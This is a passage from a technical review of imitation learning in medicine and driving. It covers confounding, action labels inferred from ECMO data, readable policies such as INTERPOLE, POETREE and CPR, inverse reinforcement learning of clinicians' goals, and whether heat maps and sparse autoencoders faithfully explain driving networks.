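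The test would succeed if the impression affected the treatment but had no other connection with the outcome, for example if $L$ were a doctor's personal habit, unrelated to how ill the patient was. The clone and the doctor would treat different patients, but the overall results would be the same.

Giving the policy another input can also make imitation impossible where it was possible before. Suppose that half of the patients are seriously ill in a way the chart does not show. A cautious doctor works half of the shifts, orders lactate for every patient and gives them all the drug. Another doctor works the other half, orders lactate only for the seriously ill and gives nobody the drug. Together they treat half of the seriously ill and half of the others, so a clone that treats a random half of patients would have the same results.

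Now suppose the clone's inputs also include whether a doctor ordered a lactate test. Two-thirds of the patients with an order received the drug, and none of those without one did. If the clone copies those rates, it still treats half of all patients, but it treats 67% of the seriously ill and 33% of the others. Its results will differ from the doctors', and whether they are better or worse depends on whom the drug helps. Zhang and colleagues simulated a driving problem with the same structure, in which the extra input was whether a car in the left lane was braking. Without that input, the policy's outcomes were almost identical to the expert's, at a distance of 0.0018, where zero is a perfect match. Adding it raised the distance to 0.2937.

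Treatment usually involves a series of decisions, and *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extended the test to sequences. Sometimes a policy can do without an input because it can reconstruct that input from others. In the paper's example, a car without a microphone can still imitate a driver who responds to car horns if its cameras show all the surrounding vehicles that would cause the honking, but not if it lacks a side camera. Similarly, a treatment policy might not need a bedside alarm as an input if it has the vital signs that set the alarm off.

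A later decision can also make up for an earlier one that the policy could not imitate. Suppose the clinicians' choice of antibiotic on the first day depended on something unrecorded, but their choice on the second day depends only on a recorded culture result and fully determines the outcome. The policy's overall patient outcomes can then still match the clinicians'. In medicine, it will often be too optimistic to assume that the second choice fully determines the outcome, because a day on the wrong antibiotic can do lasting harm.

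Even when the diagram rules out imitation in general, the recorded data can sometimes make it possible. If a drug affects survival only through blood pressure, for instance, researchers may be able to look for a policy that reproduces the blood pressures patients had under the clinicians' care. Zhang and colleagues provide an algorithm for finding measures that can substitute for the outcome in this way, and they tested it on synthetic data.

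Applying any of this to intensive care is difficult. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes the existing methods as designed for short problems with few variables, and the adjustment as impractical for long problems with many. It proposes two new algorithms to address this. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses earlier parts of each trajectory to correct for hidden influences, including some that the expert could not see either. Its method did better than earlier causal methods in tests that included simulated robots.

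All these methods depend on assumptions about what influences what, which the demonstrations cannot fully confirm. For example, someone has to know that doctors look at the patient's skin colour, or that one consultant orders more tests than another. As in off-policy evaluation, a readable model can help people judge these assumptions.

### Actions inferred from the patient's readings

The mathematics of imitability takes for granted that the data include the expert's actions, but in the ECMO study Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues had to infer them. Their 78 children, all treated at one hospital in Dallas, had trajectories averaging 215 hours, or nearly 17,000 patient-hours in total. The researchers described each hour by 48 values: the averages of 23 measurements, the change in each since the hour before, the type of ECMO and whether the child was on it. They then labelled the action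 for each of four variables by comparing its average $x_t$ in one hour with its average in the next:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \text{increase} & \text{if } x_{t+1} - x_t > \delta \\ \text{decrease} & \text{if } x_{t+1} - x_t < -\delta \\ \text{same} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Physicians chose the threshold $\delta$ for each variable.

| Variable | Threshold | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial PO2 | 25 mmHg | Oxygen pressure in the child's blood |
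| Arterial PCO2 | 5 mmHg | Carbon dioxide pressure in the child's blood |
| SpO2 | 5% | Share of the child's haemoglobin carrying oxygen |
| FiO2 | 10% | Oxygen concentration in the gas supplied to the child |

The study calls all four "knobs", but a clinician sets only one of them, FiO2. The other three are measurements of the child. The labelled actions don't include gas flow, which the paper gives as an example of what clinicians adjust.

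The researchers compared XGBoost with 200 small decision trees, an ordinary three-layer neural network, and TabPFN, a network that its developers had already trained on many synthetic tables. TabPFN takes labelled examples and a new case as input and outputs a probability without further training. Each model first predicted whether a variable would change and then in which direction. The researchers tested the models on each child in turn, using the other 77 as training data. TabPFN generally scored best, and its probabilities were the most reliable.

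For three of the four variables, though, these scores are better read as measuring how well the models forecast a child's physiology. The models take each variable's current value as an input, and that value limits how much the variable can change. A child whose oxygen saturation is already 96% cannot gain more than five points, so a model can rule out "increase" without having learned anything about clinicians.

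Random variation also makes the labels predictable. Suppose nobody touches the machine, and the child's PO2 varies randomly from hour to hour around an average of 90 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 20. After a reading of 130, there is a 77% chance that the next reading will be more than 25 mmHg lower, which the study's rule would label as a clinician's decision to decrease PO2. After a reading of 90, the chance is 11%. A model could therefore predict "decisions" quite well even though no clinician had made any. The effect would be weaker in a real child, whose successive readings are more alike.

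The labels can also miss real decisions. If a nurse notices a child's saturation slipping and corrects it in time, the hourly average barely changes and the label is "same". The labels can miss even a large change in FiO2. If a clinician raises it from 40% to 60% at 10:30, the hourly averages are 40, 50 and 60, and neither step exceeds the threshold of 10. If the clinician makes the same change at 10:50, the label belongs to the hour from 10:00 to 11:00, whose average has already risen by about three points. The model receives that average as an input, so the input already reflects the start of the action the model is supposed to predict.

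The size of a change in blood gases cannot show who or what caused it, but the labels are defensible. An ECMO machine does much of the work of a child's lungs, so large changes may often follow an adjustment, and the physicians chose thresholds meant to exclude ordinary fluctuation. Comparing the labels with machine logs or nursing notes for even a few children would show how often they correspond to real adjustments. Until someone does that, the study's claim to have a strong baseline for clinicians' behaviour is most plausible for FiO2.

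The decision trees that the researchers fitted to the models' disagreements have the same weakness. Across the three models, the six features that most often defined a disagreement were used 45 times, and 33 of those uses involve one of the four variables used to make the labels. That could mean clinicians pay attention to oxygen and carbon dioxide, or it could result from how the researchers built the labels.

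The trees measure the gap between the recorded label (1 for a change, 0 for none) and the model's predicted probability of a change, and "disagreement" is also a misleading word for that gap. In TabPFN's cluster of 986 hours with FiO2 above 36%, the average gap was 0.11. A model that correctly gave each of those hours a 6% chance of a change would have the same average gap, because $2 \times 0.06 \times 0.94 \approx 0.11$. The cluster may just contain hours in which changes are hard to predict.

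Dividing time into fixed intervals can distort the order of events even when a database records every action. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) studied intensive-care patients on insulin infusions, using MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. Suppose that, in an interval starting at 10:00, a nurse measures high glucose at 10:10 and raises the insulin at 10:20. A common way of preparing the data pairs each interval's action with the *previous* interval's measurements. The insulin increase then seems to respond to glucose measured before 10:00, and the high reading seems to come after the increase. This reversal affected more than 70% of the glucose readings and insulin adjustments that fell within the same interval. A policy trained on such data would learn from events in the wrong order.

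Frost and colleagues tested the consequences on 30 virtual patients with diabetes, in a simulator that American regulators accept as a substitute for some animal studies. A trained program acted as the clinician. Every policy trained on four-hour intervals, including one trained by behavioural cloning, did worse than that program. The simulated decisions came at random times, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates, so the size of the effect may differ in practice. Four hours is the usual interval in sepsis research. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) compared it with intervals of one, two and eight hours because of concerns that it misrepresents how patients' conditions change.

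### Many clinicians and their mistakes

Suppose that 70% of a hospital's clinicians would give a drug to patients with a certain chart, and the other 30% would not. A policy that uses only the information in the chart can agree with them at most 70% of the time, by always giving the drug. If it does better on held-out records, it must have some clue to who was on duty, which could come from ordering habits, such as those of the cautious doctor who tests everybody. Very high agreement is therefore suspicious where clinicians are known to differ.

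Always choosing the majority's treatment also removes random errors but makes widely shared ones more frequent. For example, if each clinician errs at random one time in ten, the policy avoids those errors because most choices are still correct. But if 60% of clinicians share a mistaken belief, the policy makes that mistake every time. A policy cloned from surgeons in the decades when they preferred radical mastectomy would have consistently recommended it and agreed closely with experts.

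Policies that output doses are usually trained to minimize squared error, which makes them learn the average of the clinicians' doses rather than the most common one. If half the clinicians give no vasopressor and the other half give 20 units, the output with the smallest squared error is 10 units, which none of them chose. That might be a sensible compromise or an ineffective dose, and the squared error doesn't show which.

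Ren and Liao cite research in which the share of intensive-care deaths that followed withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment ranged from 0% to 84%. Policies cloned from units at opposite ends of that range could learn to treat the same dying patient very differently. These differences may reflect patients' wishes, local law or religion as well as medical opinion, so neither unit is necessarily making a mistake.

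Matsson suggests that policies built from the most common treatments could reduce unwarranted variation in practice. This seems promising where the common treatment is known to be good and the variation comes from haste or inexperience. But where nobody knows which treatment is better, standardising would remove variation that might have helped researchers find out.

In preliminary work on sepsis, *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) found that giving a model data on clinicians' actions did not significantly improve its predictions of how severe the illness would become. The paper suggests that clinicians' actions and patients' outcomes may not vary enough for a policy to learn from. The treatments may also have had small effects over the period studied, or the data may have been too coarse to detect them. In any of these cases, it would be hard to tell from such records whether the clinicians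 being copied were right.

### Would another hospital reveal the fault?

A defender of testing could reply that a policy should be checked at more than one hospital before anyone trusts it. Testing on records from elsewhere, known as external validation, would have caught the lactate rule if the second hospital tested its patients on a fixed schedule. Agreement would have fallen from 98% to 77%, so the developers would have known something was wrong without reading the policy.

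But if doctors at the second hospital also order lactate when they are worried, agreement stays at 98%, and testing at more hospitals with the same habit would not help. External validation exposes a shortcut only where the practice behind it differs, and many practices are widespread because doctors learn from the same textbooks and guidelines. Doctors at many hospitals reduce vasopressors for dying patients, for example, so a policy that had learned the wrong rule from comfort care could pass validation at all of them.

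A fall in agreement is also hard to interpret. A sound policy that responds to blood pressure would still agree less with clinicians at a hospital that starts the drug at a lower pressure. The developers would see agreement fall for both policies and would still have to find out which one was faulty. Retraining on the new hospital's records might replace one local shortcut with another.

Recent studies show how hard it is to run a demanding external test. Ren and Liao describe their test on MIMIC-IV as external validation. In that test, MedDT recommended lower vasopressor doses when a fast heart rate and high lactate accompanied falling blood pressure than when blood pressure fell alone, which is the opposite of what the researchers consider safe. However, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and cover overlapping years. The test is useful evidence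 about newer records, but it provides little evidence of how the policy would do among different clinicians.

Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, studied a bigger change of setting. They examined whether the AI Clinician, which had learned from intensive-care records, could be used earlier in a patient's care, in the emergency department. Doctors there have known the patient for only minutes or hours, and many test results have yet to arrive, so it was unclear whether the data would be adequate. The policy's previous results on other hospitals' records could not settle the question, because those records also came from intensive care, where measurements are frequent.

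External validation can also repeat a mistake made in preparing the data. In the insulin simulations, Frost and colleagues compared the policies' actual performance with an off-policy estimate made from the same prepared data. For policies trained on two-hour or four-hour intervals, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times better than the actual performance. A second hospital's records, divided into the same intervals, could produce the same overestimate.

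A prospective trial avoids this problem because the policy has to deal with patients as they are. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026 and found that three included a prospective trial in people, two used simulators, and 45 relied entirely on old records. The studies mostly aimed to improve on clinicians rather than copy them, but imitation-learned policies face the same obstacles to a trial.

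A much easier test would expose the lactate rule. As with the policy that repeats yesterday's prescription, a developer can delete one input, here the lactate order, and see whether the decision changes. This takes only one hospital's records and doesn't require treating any patients. But the developer must first suspect the right input. With 48 inputs, there are 1,128 pairs to check as well as the single inputs, and a shortcut might depend on three or more together. If the policy were a short list of rules, a clinician could find "lactate ordered" by reading the list.

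## Can a policy be readable and still match the experts?

A short list of rules would be of little use if it predicted clinicians' choices much worse than a neural network does, and the simplest readable policies appear to do so. On the antibiotics task, Deuschel and colleagues fitted one fixed weighted sum of the patient's measurements. Its ranking score was 0.57, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.84 for their best network. An ordinary decision tree that Pace and colleagues tried on nearly the same task scored 0.50.

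However, these simple policies ignored the patient's history, which the networks received. The gap therefore reflects both the constraint of being readable and the missing history. Three methods published between 2021 and 2024 are designed to use the history and still show how the policy reaches its decision.

### Three ways to include the patient's history

INTERPOLE, from Hüyük and colleagues, summarises the history as a belief about the patient's condition. They applied it to visits, six months apart, by people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a research database. At each visit the doctor decides whether to order an MRI scan, which can show whether the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, is unusually small. The patient is in one of three conditions: normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. After each visit the belief changes according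 to

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto \sum_{s} b_t(s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, O(z_t \mid a_t, s')$$

Here $b_t(s)$ is the probability the doctor gives to condition $s$, $T$ is the doctor's estimate of the probability that the patient moves from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a_t$, and $O$ is the doctor's estimate of the probability of result $z_t$ in condition $s'$. Suppose the doctor's beliefs are 50% normal, 40% mild impairment and 10% dementia. A scan then shows a small hippocampus, which the doctor expects in 10%, 50% and 80% of patients with those conditions. If the doctor assumes the condition has not changed, the beliefs become 15%, 61% and 24%.

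The three beliefs can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty in one condition. Each action also has a point, and the policy favours the action whose point is nearest to the belief. With two actions, the boundary between them is a straight line. If that line is where the belief in mild impairment is 50%, the result in the example moves the patient's point across it, and the policy now favours another scan. INTERPOLE estimates $T$, $O$ and the boundary together, and allows for the possibility that the doctor is wrong about the disease.

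INTERPOLE can in principle describe doctors who scan patients with mild impairment but stop once dementia is certain, although Pace and colleagues argue that it cannot. It uses straight lines to divide a triangle of possible beliefs about the diagnosis, and one line can separate the corner where dementia is certain from the rest. The INTERPOLE policy that Pace and colleagues fitted did miss this pattern.

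The POETREE method uses a decision tree. At each branching point, the chance of taking the right-hand branch is $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, $x$ contains the latest observations and a numerical summary of the history, and $w$ and $b$ are learned parameters. Each end point, or leaf, gives a probability for each action, a new history summary for the next visit, and a prediction of what the doctor will observe then. Training starts with two leaves and splits them one at a time, keeping a split only if it improves predictions for patients set aside for validation. It then removes branches that few patients reach.

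To make the tree readable, Pace and colleagues keep only the largest weight at each branching point, so that each branching point becomes a threshold on one variable. The fitted tree calls for another scan if the hippocampus is small and the dementia rating is not yet severe. Once the rating is severe, it calls for no scan, as published guidelines advise. The same tree applies at every visit, but the summary of a patient's history changes which branches the patient is likely to take. Deuschel and colleagues object that simplifying the tree after training makes it less accurate.

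In Contextualized Policy Recovery (CPR), the method that Deuschel and colleagues propose, a network turns the history into a new weighted sum at each step:

$$P(a_t = 1) = \sigma(\theta_t \cdot x_t + c_t), \qquad (\theta_t, c_t) = g(x_1, a_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

For antibiotics, $x_t$ holds the seven measurements, $\theta_t$ holds their weights and $c_t$ is a baseline. The network $g$ takes the earlier measurements and prescriptions as input, in order. The researchers use the previous day's average measurements as $x_t$, so that no measurement taken after today's prescription is used to predict it.

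### One rule, read aloud

For a patient who received antibiotics yesterday, the fitted baseline is positive and the weight on creatinine is negative. A clinician might read this as a tendency to continue antibiotics that weakens when creatinine is high, because high creatinine can be a sign of poor kidney function. For example, if the baseline is 1.5 and the creatinine weight is −0.8 per standard deviation, the chance of a prescription is 82% when every measurement is average. It falls to 48% if creatinine is two standard deviations higher.

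For a patient who received no prescription yesterday, the baseline is negative, and higher potassium makes a prescription more likely. A reader can see the weight on potassium and challenge it, as a clinician probably would. Deuschel and colleagues link it to the balance of salts in the blood during infections, but the infection marker they cite is low sodium, which only weakly supports a rule about high potassium.

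The rules also support the concern that the policy repeats yesterday's prescription. After the first day, they fall into two groups. In one, 99.8% of the rules belong to patients who received antibiotics the day before, and in the other, 99.3% belong to patients who did not. Much of what the policy learned is therefore to repeat the previous day's decision, which works well on the records because treatment seldom changed. When the researchers grouped 2,938 patients by their fitted rules, 71% were in either a group treated throughout (1,707 patients) or a group never treated (384).

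Readability exposed this reliance but did not remove it.

### How well the readable policies scored

| Method | Task | Patients | Readable policy | Black-box network in the same study | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERPOLE (2021) | MRI scans | 1,737 | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| POETREE (2022) | MRI scans | 1,625 | 0.62 | 0.59 | +0.03 |
| POETREE (2022) | Antibiotics | 4,222 | 0.68 | 0.67 | +0.01 |
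| CPR (2024) | MRI scans | 1,605 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| CPR (2024) | Antibiotics | 4,195 | 0.82 | 0.84 | −0.02 |

At face value, the readable policies' ranking scores (AUROC) are almost as good as those of unreadable ones, but a readable policy can also look good because it is compared with a weak model. Pace and colleagues compared POETREE with a network that scored 0.67 on antibiotics. When Deuschel and colleagues trained networks on the same eight measurements, the networks scored 0.81 and 0.82, well above POETREE's 0.68. The size of this gap is uncertain because the two teams selected patients slightly differently, and Deuschel and colleagues copied POETREE's score from the earlier paper rather than rerunning it. Still, the claim that POETREE lost no accuracy depends on a weak comparison.

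The MRI results are similarly unstable. INTERPOLE scored 0.60 when its developers tested it, but 0.44, which is worse than guessing, when Pace and colleagues did. A plain weighted sum scored 0.66 in tests by Deuschel and colleagues, higher than INTERPOLE or POETREE scored in any of these papers.

CPR provides the best evidence of the three because it was compared with strong networks trained on the same patients. The difference on antibiotics means that the best network correctly ranks about two more out of every 100 pairs of one treated and one untreated step. On MRI scans there was no difference. Even a separate weighted sum for each combination of past results reached 0.71 there, so a network had little room to do better. Adding the patient's age and gender raised CPR's score from 0.72 to 0.763. This helped more than switching to a black box, although the networks did not receive the two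 extra inputs.

The antibiotics comparison lacks a useful baseline, an ordinary weighted sum with yesterday's prescription as an eighth input. Because treatment seldom changed, this baseline might perform nearly as well as CPR without a network to generate its weights. Newer work by Matsson makes this plausible. In modelling treatment for Alzheimer's disease, rheumatoid arthritis, sepsis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, readable models performed about as well as black boxes when given the latest information and a few simple summaries of the past.

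For records made up of named measurements, then, much of the gap in matching clinicians that seemed to come from readability came from leaving out the patient's history. For resemblance to clinicians, this supports Rudin's view more than the view that readable policies usually match experts less well.

Readability is harder to measure. Pace and colleagues asked five British clinicians to rate out of ten how well they understood each model's decisions. The ordinary decision tree scored highest, at 9.3, but did no better than guessing on antibiotics. POETREE scored 8.3, INTERPOLE 7.3, and the network, shown with a list of its most important features, 0.3. The sample is tiny, but the scores suggest a trade-off between readability and matching the experts, even among the readable policies.

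### Auditing a rule that changes every day

One weighted sum of seven measurements is easy to check, but CPR can produce thousands of them. It gives every patient the same rule on the first day, then can give each patient a different rule on each later day. For 4,195 patients with up to six days each, that is as many as 21,000 rules, which is more than anyone will read, and new patients will add more.

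The most important influence, yesterday's prescription, is also missing from the rule's seven terms because it acts through the network that generates the weights. A clinician looking at one patient's rule would see a high baseline but not what raised it. The researchers discovered the connection only by comparing thousands of rules.

INTERPOLE is much easier to audit as a whole. With three conditions, two actions and twelve possible observations, about 100 numbers define the entire policy, and they stay the same for every patient. POETREE has a single tree, but it summarizes the history in numbers that have no clinical meaning. CPR matches clinicians best and relies most on a neural network. These methods therefore still trade accuracy against interpretability. A reader of CPR can understand each decision but has no compact description of the policy.

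Deuschel and colleagues partly address this with a version of CPR that also includes past measurements and prescriptions as visible terms in the sum, so a clinician could see yesterday's prescription directly. They found that the most recent observations almost always had the largest effects. A network still produces the weights, though, so checking them for one patient does not show what they will be for the next.

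An auditor can also ask narrower questions, such as whether the weight on temperature is ever negative. A program could check this by generating the rule for every history in the records, which would catch some absurd rules, but only for those histories. Matsson proposes choosing a small set of real cases that represent current practice and using them to explain where a new policy differs from it. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) narrows the review to a few situations in which clinicians make very different choices.

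Both approaches make a policy manageable to read by leaving out most of it. They are most likely to leave out how it treats rare patients. For example, CPR's pattern of stopping antibiotics when creatinine is high came from a subgroup with only seven observations in the training data, and an average over all patients could easily hide that pattern.

### Does the rule give the clinician's reason?

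CPR gives creatinine a negative weight, so high creatinine makes the policy less likely to continue antibiotics. Deuschel and colleagues attribute this to doctors weighing the risk of side effects. That explanation is medically sensible, but the weight would look the same if doctors had stopped antibiotics because many of these patients were moving to comfort care, a change the seven measurements do not record.

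This ambiguity matters mainly to someone auditing the doctors, since the policy responds to creatinine whatever they were thinking.

A simulation by Hüyük and colleagues shows how two different accounts of doctors' reasoning can fit the same behaviour. The simulated doctors underestimated how often a test misses disease, and declared a patient healthy once they were about 90% confident, which usually took two negative results. Their method, INTERPOLE, recovered the 90% threshold. A rival method, which assumed that the doctors understood the test correctly, put the threshold at about 70%. Both methods appeared to reproduce the doctors' decisions. The simulation favoured INTERPOLE because the simulated doctors reasoned exactly as it assumes, which real doctors may not.

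Hüyük and colleagues therefore do not claim to identify anyone's real intentions, but they use the fitted beliefs to estimate that 6.5% of patients seem to have received a late diagnosis and that 19% of the scans may have been unnecessary. Those estimates depend on how accurate the fitted beliefs are. Pace and colleagues instead flag visits at which their tree was 90% certain of a scan and the doctor ordered none, which made up 8.4% of the data. Even a perfectly calibrated model that is 90% certain will be wrong one time in ten, so many of these visits may reflect ordinary variation rather than mistakes.

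### Recovering goals instead of rules

Some researchers try to recover the clinician's goal directly. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) contrasts a rule, such as giving vasopressors when blood pressure is low, with the goal behind it, such as keeping the pressure above 65. A goal should still apply in a hospital that uses different drugs, but a rule about a particular drug may not.

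Demonstrations never determine a unique reward. Suppose a clinician who can give either vasopressors or fluids always gives vasopressors. If the clinician is maximising a reward, we can infer only that vasopressors earn at least as much as fluids. Rewards of 1 for vasopressors and 0 for fluids fit this behaviour, and so do rewards of 100 and 99.

Occasional inconsistency adds some information. A common model of a clinician who does not always make the best choice is

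$$P(\text{vasopressors}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_V - r_F)}}$$

where $r_V$ and $r_F$ are the rewards for vasopressors and fluids, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the clinician follows them. If clinicians choose vasopressors 73% of the time, $\beta(r_V - r_F)$ must be about 1. A difference of 1 with $\beta = 1$ fits, but so does a difference of 10 with $\beta = 0.1$. The records cannot distinguish a mild preference that clinicians follow fairly reliably from a strong one that they follow erratically. A method can fix $\beta$ in advance to get a single answer for the difference, but that answer then rests partly on an assumption.

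The uncertainty is more serious when it concerns what the clinician values. Suppose vasopressors raise these patients' blood pressure and lower their lactate, while fluids do neither. A reward for higher pressure and a reward for lower lactate would each fully explain why the clinician chose vasopressors. But if another hospital has one drug that only raises pressure and another that only lowers lactate, the two rewards lead to different drug choices, and the first hospital's data can't show which is right. Recovering the clinician's goal was supposed to help most in new settings like this one.

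A series of decisions leaves even more freedom. For any function $\Phi$ of the patient's condition, one can add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from condition $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. Over a whole stay, the added amounts cancel except at the start and the end. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end, the total changes by an amount that depends only on how the patient arrived, so the best treatment remains the same. The new reward may nevertheless appear to value quite different things.

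When researchers report a clinician's goal, they have therefore found one goal, among those they searched, that fits the records under their assumptions. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* lists two such assumptions behind inverse reinforcement learning in medicine: that clinicians acted near-optimally, and that their behaviour reflects a coherent reward. Both are doubtful when the records come from many clinicians who treat similar patients differently.

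Chang and colleagues encountered this problem in data on 9,404 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. One network predicted how 29 measurements would look two hours later under each combination of fluids and vasopressors, assuming no unobserved confounders. The reward then scored the predicted measurements:

$$r(s') = f_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(s'_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve for one measurement $s'_j$, such as lactate, so a reader can plot it and see which values raise the reward. Training alternated between teaching a policy to collect the reward and teaching the reward model to distinguish the clinicians' decisions from the policy's.

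The researchers also tried a version with straight lines in place of curves. Both versions matched about 75% of the clinicians' decisions, but they implied very different goals. The curved reward fell once lactate exceeded 2 and rose once mean blood pressure passed 65. The straight-line reward favoured higher lactate, lower systolic blood pressure and deeper unconsciousness, and the policy trained on it prescribed fluids but never vasopressors.

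Chang and colleagues prefer the curves because they agree better with clinical guidelines. That is a good reason for someone designing a reward, but it is circular for an audit of clinicians, because the auditor wants to know whether the clinicians followed the guidelines. The curves also favoured a systolic pressure of around 200 and a heart rate of 20, which no clinician would aim for.

The matching score is weak evidence about either reward. When the researchers removed the part of training that kept the policy close to a behavioural clone early on, the match for the version with curves fell from 74.7% to 12.9%. They could check the recovered rewards properly only in a sepsis simulator where they had written the true reward themselves. When that reward was curved, the version with curves came closer to it.

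An earlier study of low blood pressure in intensive care, by Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), used a decision tree as the reward. According to Chang and colleagues, the tree could handle only five features because the number of combinations grew exponentially, and this readable model matched fewer decisions than a deep network did (64% versus 71%). Separate curves avoid the exponential growth because each additional feature needs only one more curve.

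### Rules for camera images

A treatment policy starts from quantities that already have names, but a driving policy starts from pixels. A colour image of 900 by 600 pixels contains 1.62 million numbers, and none of them means "pedestrian". A weighted sum of these numbers would be useless as well as unreadable, because a pedestrian who moves half a metre to the left falls on different pixels with different weights. Chang and colleagues warn that additive models may not work well on images, where meaning depends on combinations of many inputs. A driving policy first has to turn pixels into features, and the features a network learns have no names, so some planners include a layer of named concepts.

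Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, make a more modest change. They took an existing imitation-learned network that drives from a single front camera and added a term to its training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i,j} \max_{l}\, \hat{s}^{\,l}_{ij}$$

The network's many feature maps respond to parts of the image, and $\hat{s}^{\,l}_{ij}$ is the scaled response of map $l$ at position $(i,j)$. Minimising the term encourages different maps to respond to different places. A heat map then shows which regions produce the strongest responses.

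The network was trained on simulated drives by a reinforcement-learning program, which served as the expert, and tested in CARLA on routes that included towns it had not seen. The table gives averages over five runs.

| | Original network, retrained | With the added term | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score (out of 100) | 53.1 | 61.9 | 78.0 |
| Route completed | 88.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Red-light violations per km | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
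| Stop-sign violations per km | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The added term improved the driving, but the policy still fell well short of its expert. On CARLA's public leaderboard, the driving score rose from 58.6 to 70.7. The size of that gain depends on the baseline, since the original network's developers reported a score of 69, while another team got 48 when it reproduced the network.

The experiment shows that a constraint meant to help interpretability need not make driving worse. But the resulting policy is still a deep network whose decision rule nobody can read, so we can't conclude that a readable driving policy can match an expert. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn measure interpretability by comparing the heat maps with the outlines of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In one town, the share of these objects that the heat map covered rose from 9% to 30%. The share of the highlighted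 area that fell on them stayed at about 2%, which suggests that the map covered more of the objects largely because it highlighted roughly three times as much of the image.

They also report that steering correlates positively with the strength of the heat map, and take this as a sign that the network attends to what matters for driving. The highest correlation is 0.19, so the map's strength accounts for less than 4% of the variation in steering.

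## Do explanations of black-box policies tell the truth?

A driving policy may brake for a reason that its explanation leaves out. A heat map over a camera image, or a sentence generated alongside the braking, can suggest that the policy braked for a cyclist, and people tend to accept such explanations when they match what a good driver would have noticed. Changing the supposed cause and checking whether the action changes gives much better evidence. Researchers have now done this with heat maps, features inside driving networks and reasons stated in words.

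### Heat maps

The heat maps that Mirzaie and Rosenhahn used show where a network's feature maps respond most strongly, but later layers can ignore a strong response. Many other methods start from the policy's output instead. The simplest computes, for every pixel $x_i$,

$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where $f(x)$ is an output such as braking strength. A pixel is bright on the map if changing it slightly would change the output a lot.

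The effect of a slight change to an image can be a poor guide to the effect of a larger one. Suppose braking strength is $\min(1, 2p)$, where $p$ is the network's estimate of the probability that a pedestrian is ahead. At $p = 0.9$ the policy brakes at full strength, and it would still do so if altering a few pixels lowered $p$ to 0.88. The gradient is therefore zero, and the pedestrian appears dark on the saliency map, even though erasing the pedestrian from the image would release the brakes.

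In 2017, NVIDIA's engineers used a different method on PilotNet, their steering network. Its convolutional layers pick out visual patterns, and its last layers turn those patterns into a steering command. The engineers averaged the responses at each position in every convolutional layer, then multiplied the averages together, working from the deepest layer back to the image. The resulting maps highlighted lane markings, road edges and other cars, as well as things an engineer might not have thought to program, such as bushes lining the road.

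PilotNet's heat maps leave out the layers that decide the steering. Replacing the weights in those layers with random numbers would make PilotNet steer nonsensically but would not change the maps. The engineers had better evidence from an experiment that tested whether the highlighted parts of the image affected the steering. Shifting those parts sideways changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting only the background had much less effect. The experiment supports the maps only roughly, because the engineers had first widened the highlighted areas by 30 pixels.

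In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues used random weights as a general check on whether heat maps reflect what a network has learned. They randomised the weights of trained image classifiers layer by layer and recomputed the maps. A map that reflects learning should change beyond recognition. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM still produced crisp outlines of the object after the higher layers were randomised. An edge detector, which involves no trained network, produced similar pictures.

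That failure would be hard to spot in driving. Lane markings, kerbs and vehicles all have strong edges, so a map that merely traced edges would seem to show where a careful driver looks. A map can also pass the check because it depends on the learned weights, yet highlight something that did not cause the action. Even a map that highlights the right location does not show what about that location mattered, as Ghassemi and colleagues argued about X-rays.

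Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, applied heat maps to recent driving networks and warn that these maps can mislead. A feature may respond to lighting, weather, or everything except a particular object, which is hard to show on a heat map. In one network, the convolutional layers also tend to produce high values in the centre of the image, where a car ahead usually appears, so this artefact could be mistaken for attention to traffic.

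### Features inside a planner

The main tool in that study is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites the internal signals of a larger one as a combination of a few features. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. If $x$ is the list of signals at some layer, the autoencoder looks for

$$x \approx Dz$$

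Each column of $D$ is one feature, meaning a particular pattern of signals, and $z$ holds the strength of each feature in the current scene. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $Dz$, while a rule keeps only the largest strengths and sets the others to zero. The method does not name the features. Researchers look at the scenes in which a feature is strongest and decide what those scenes have in common. (In a planner such as Kenny and colleagues' CW-Net, by contrast, the designers choose the concepts.)

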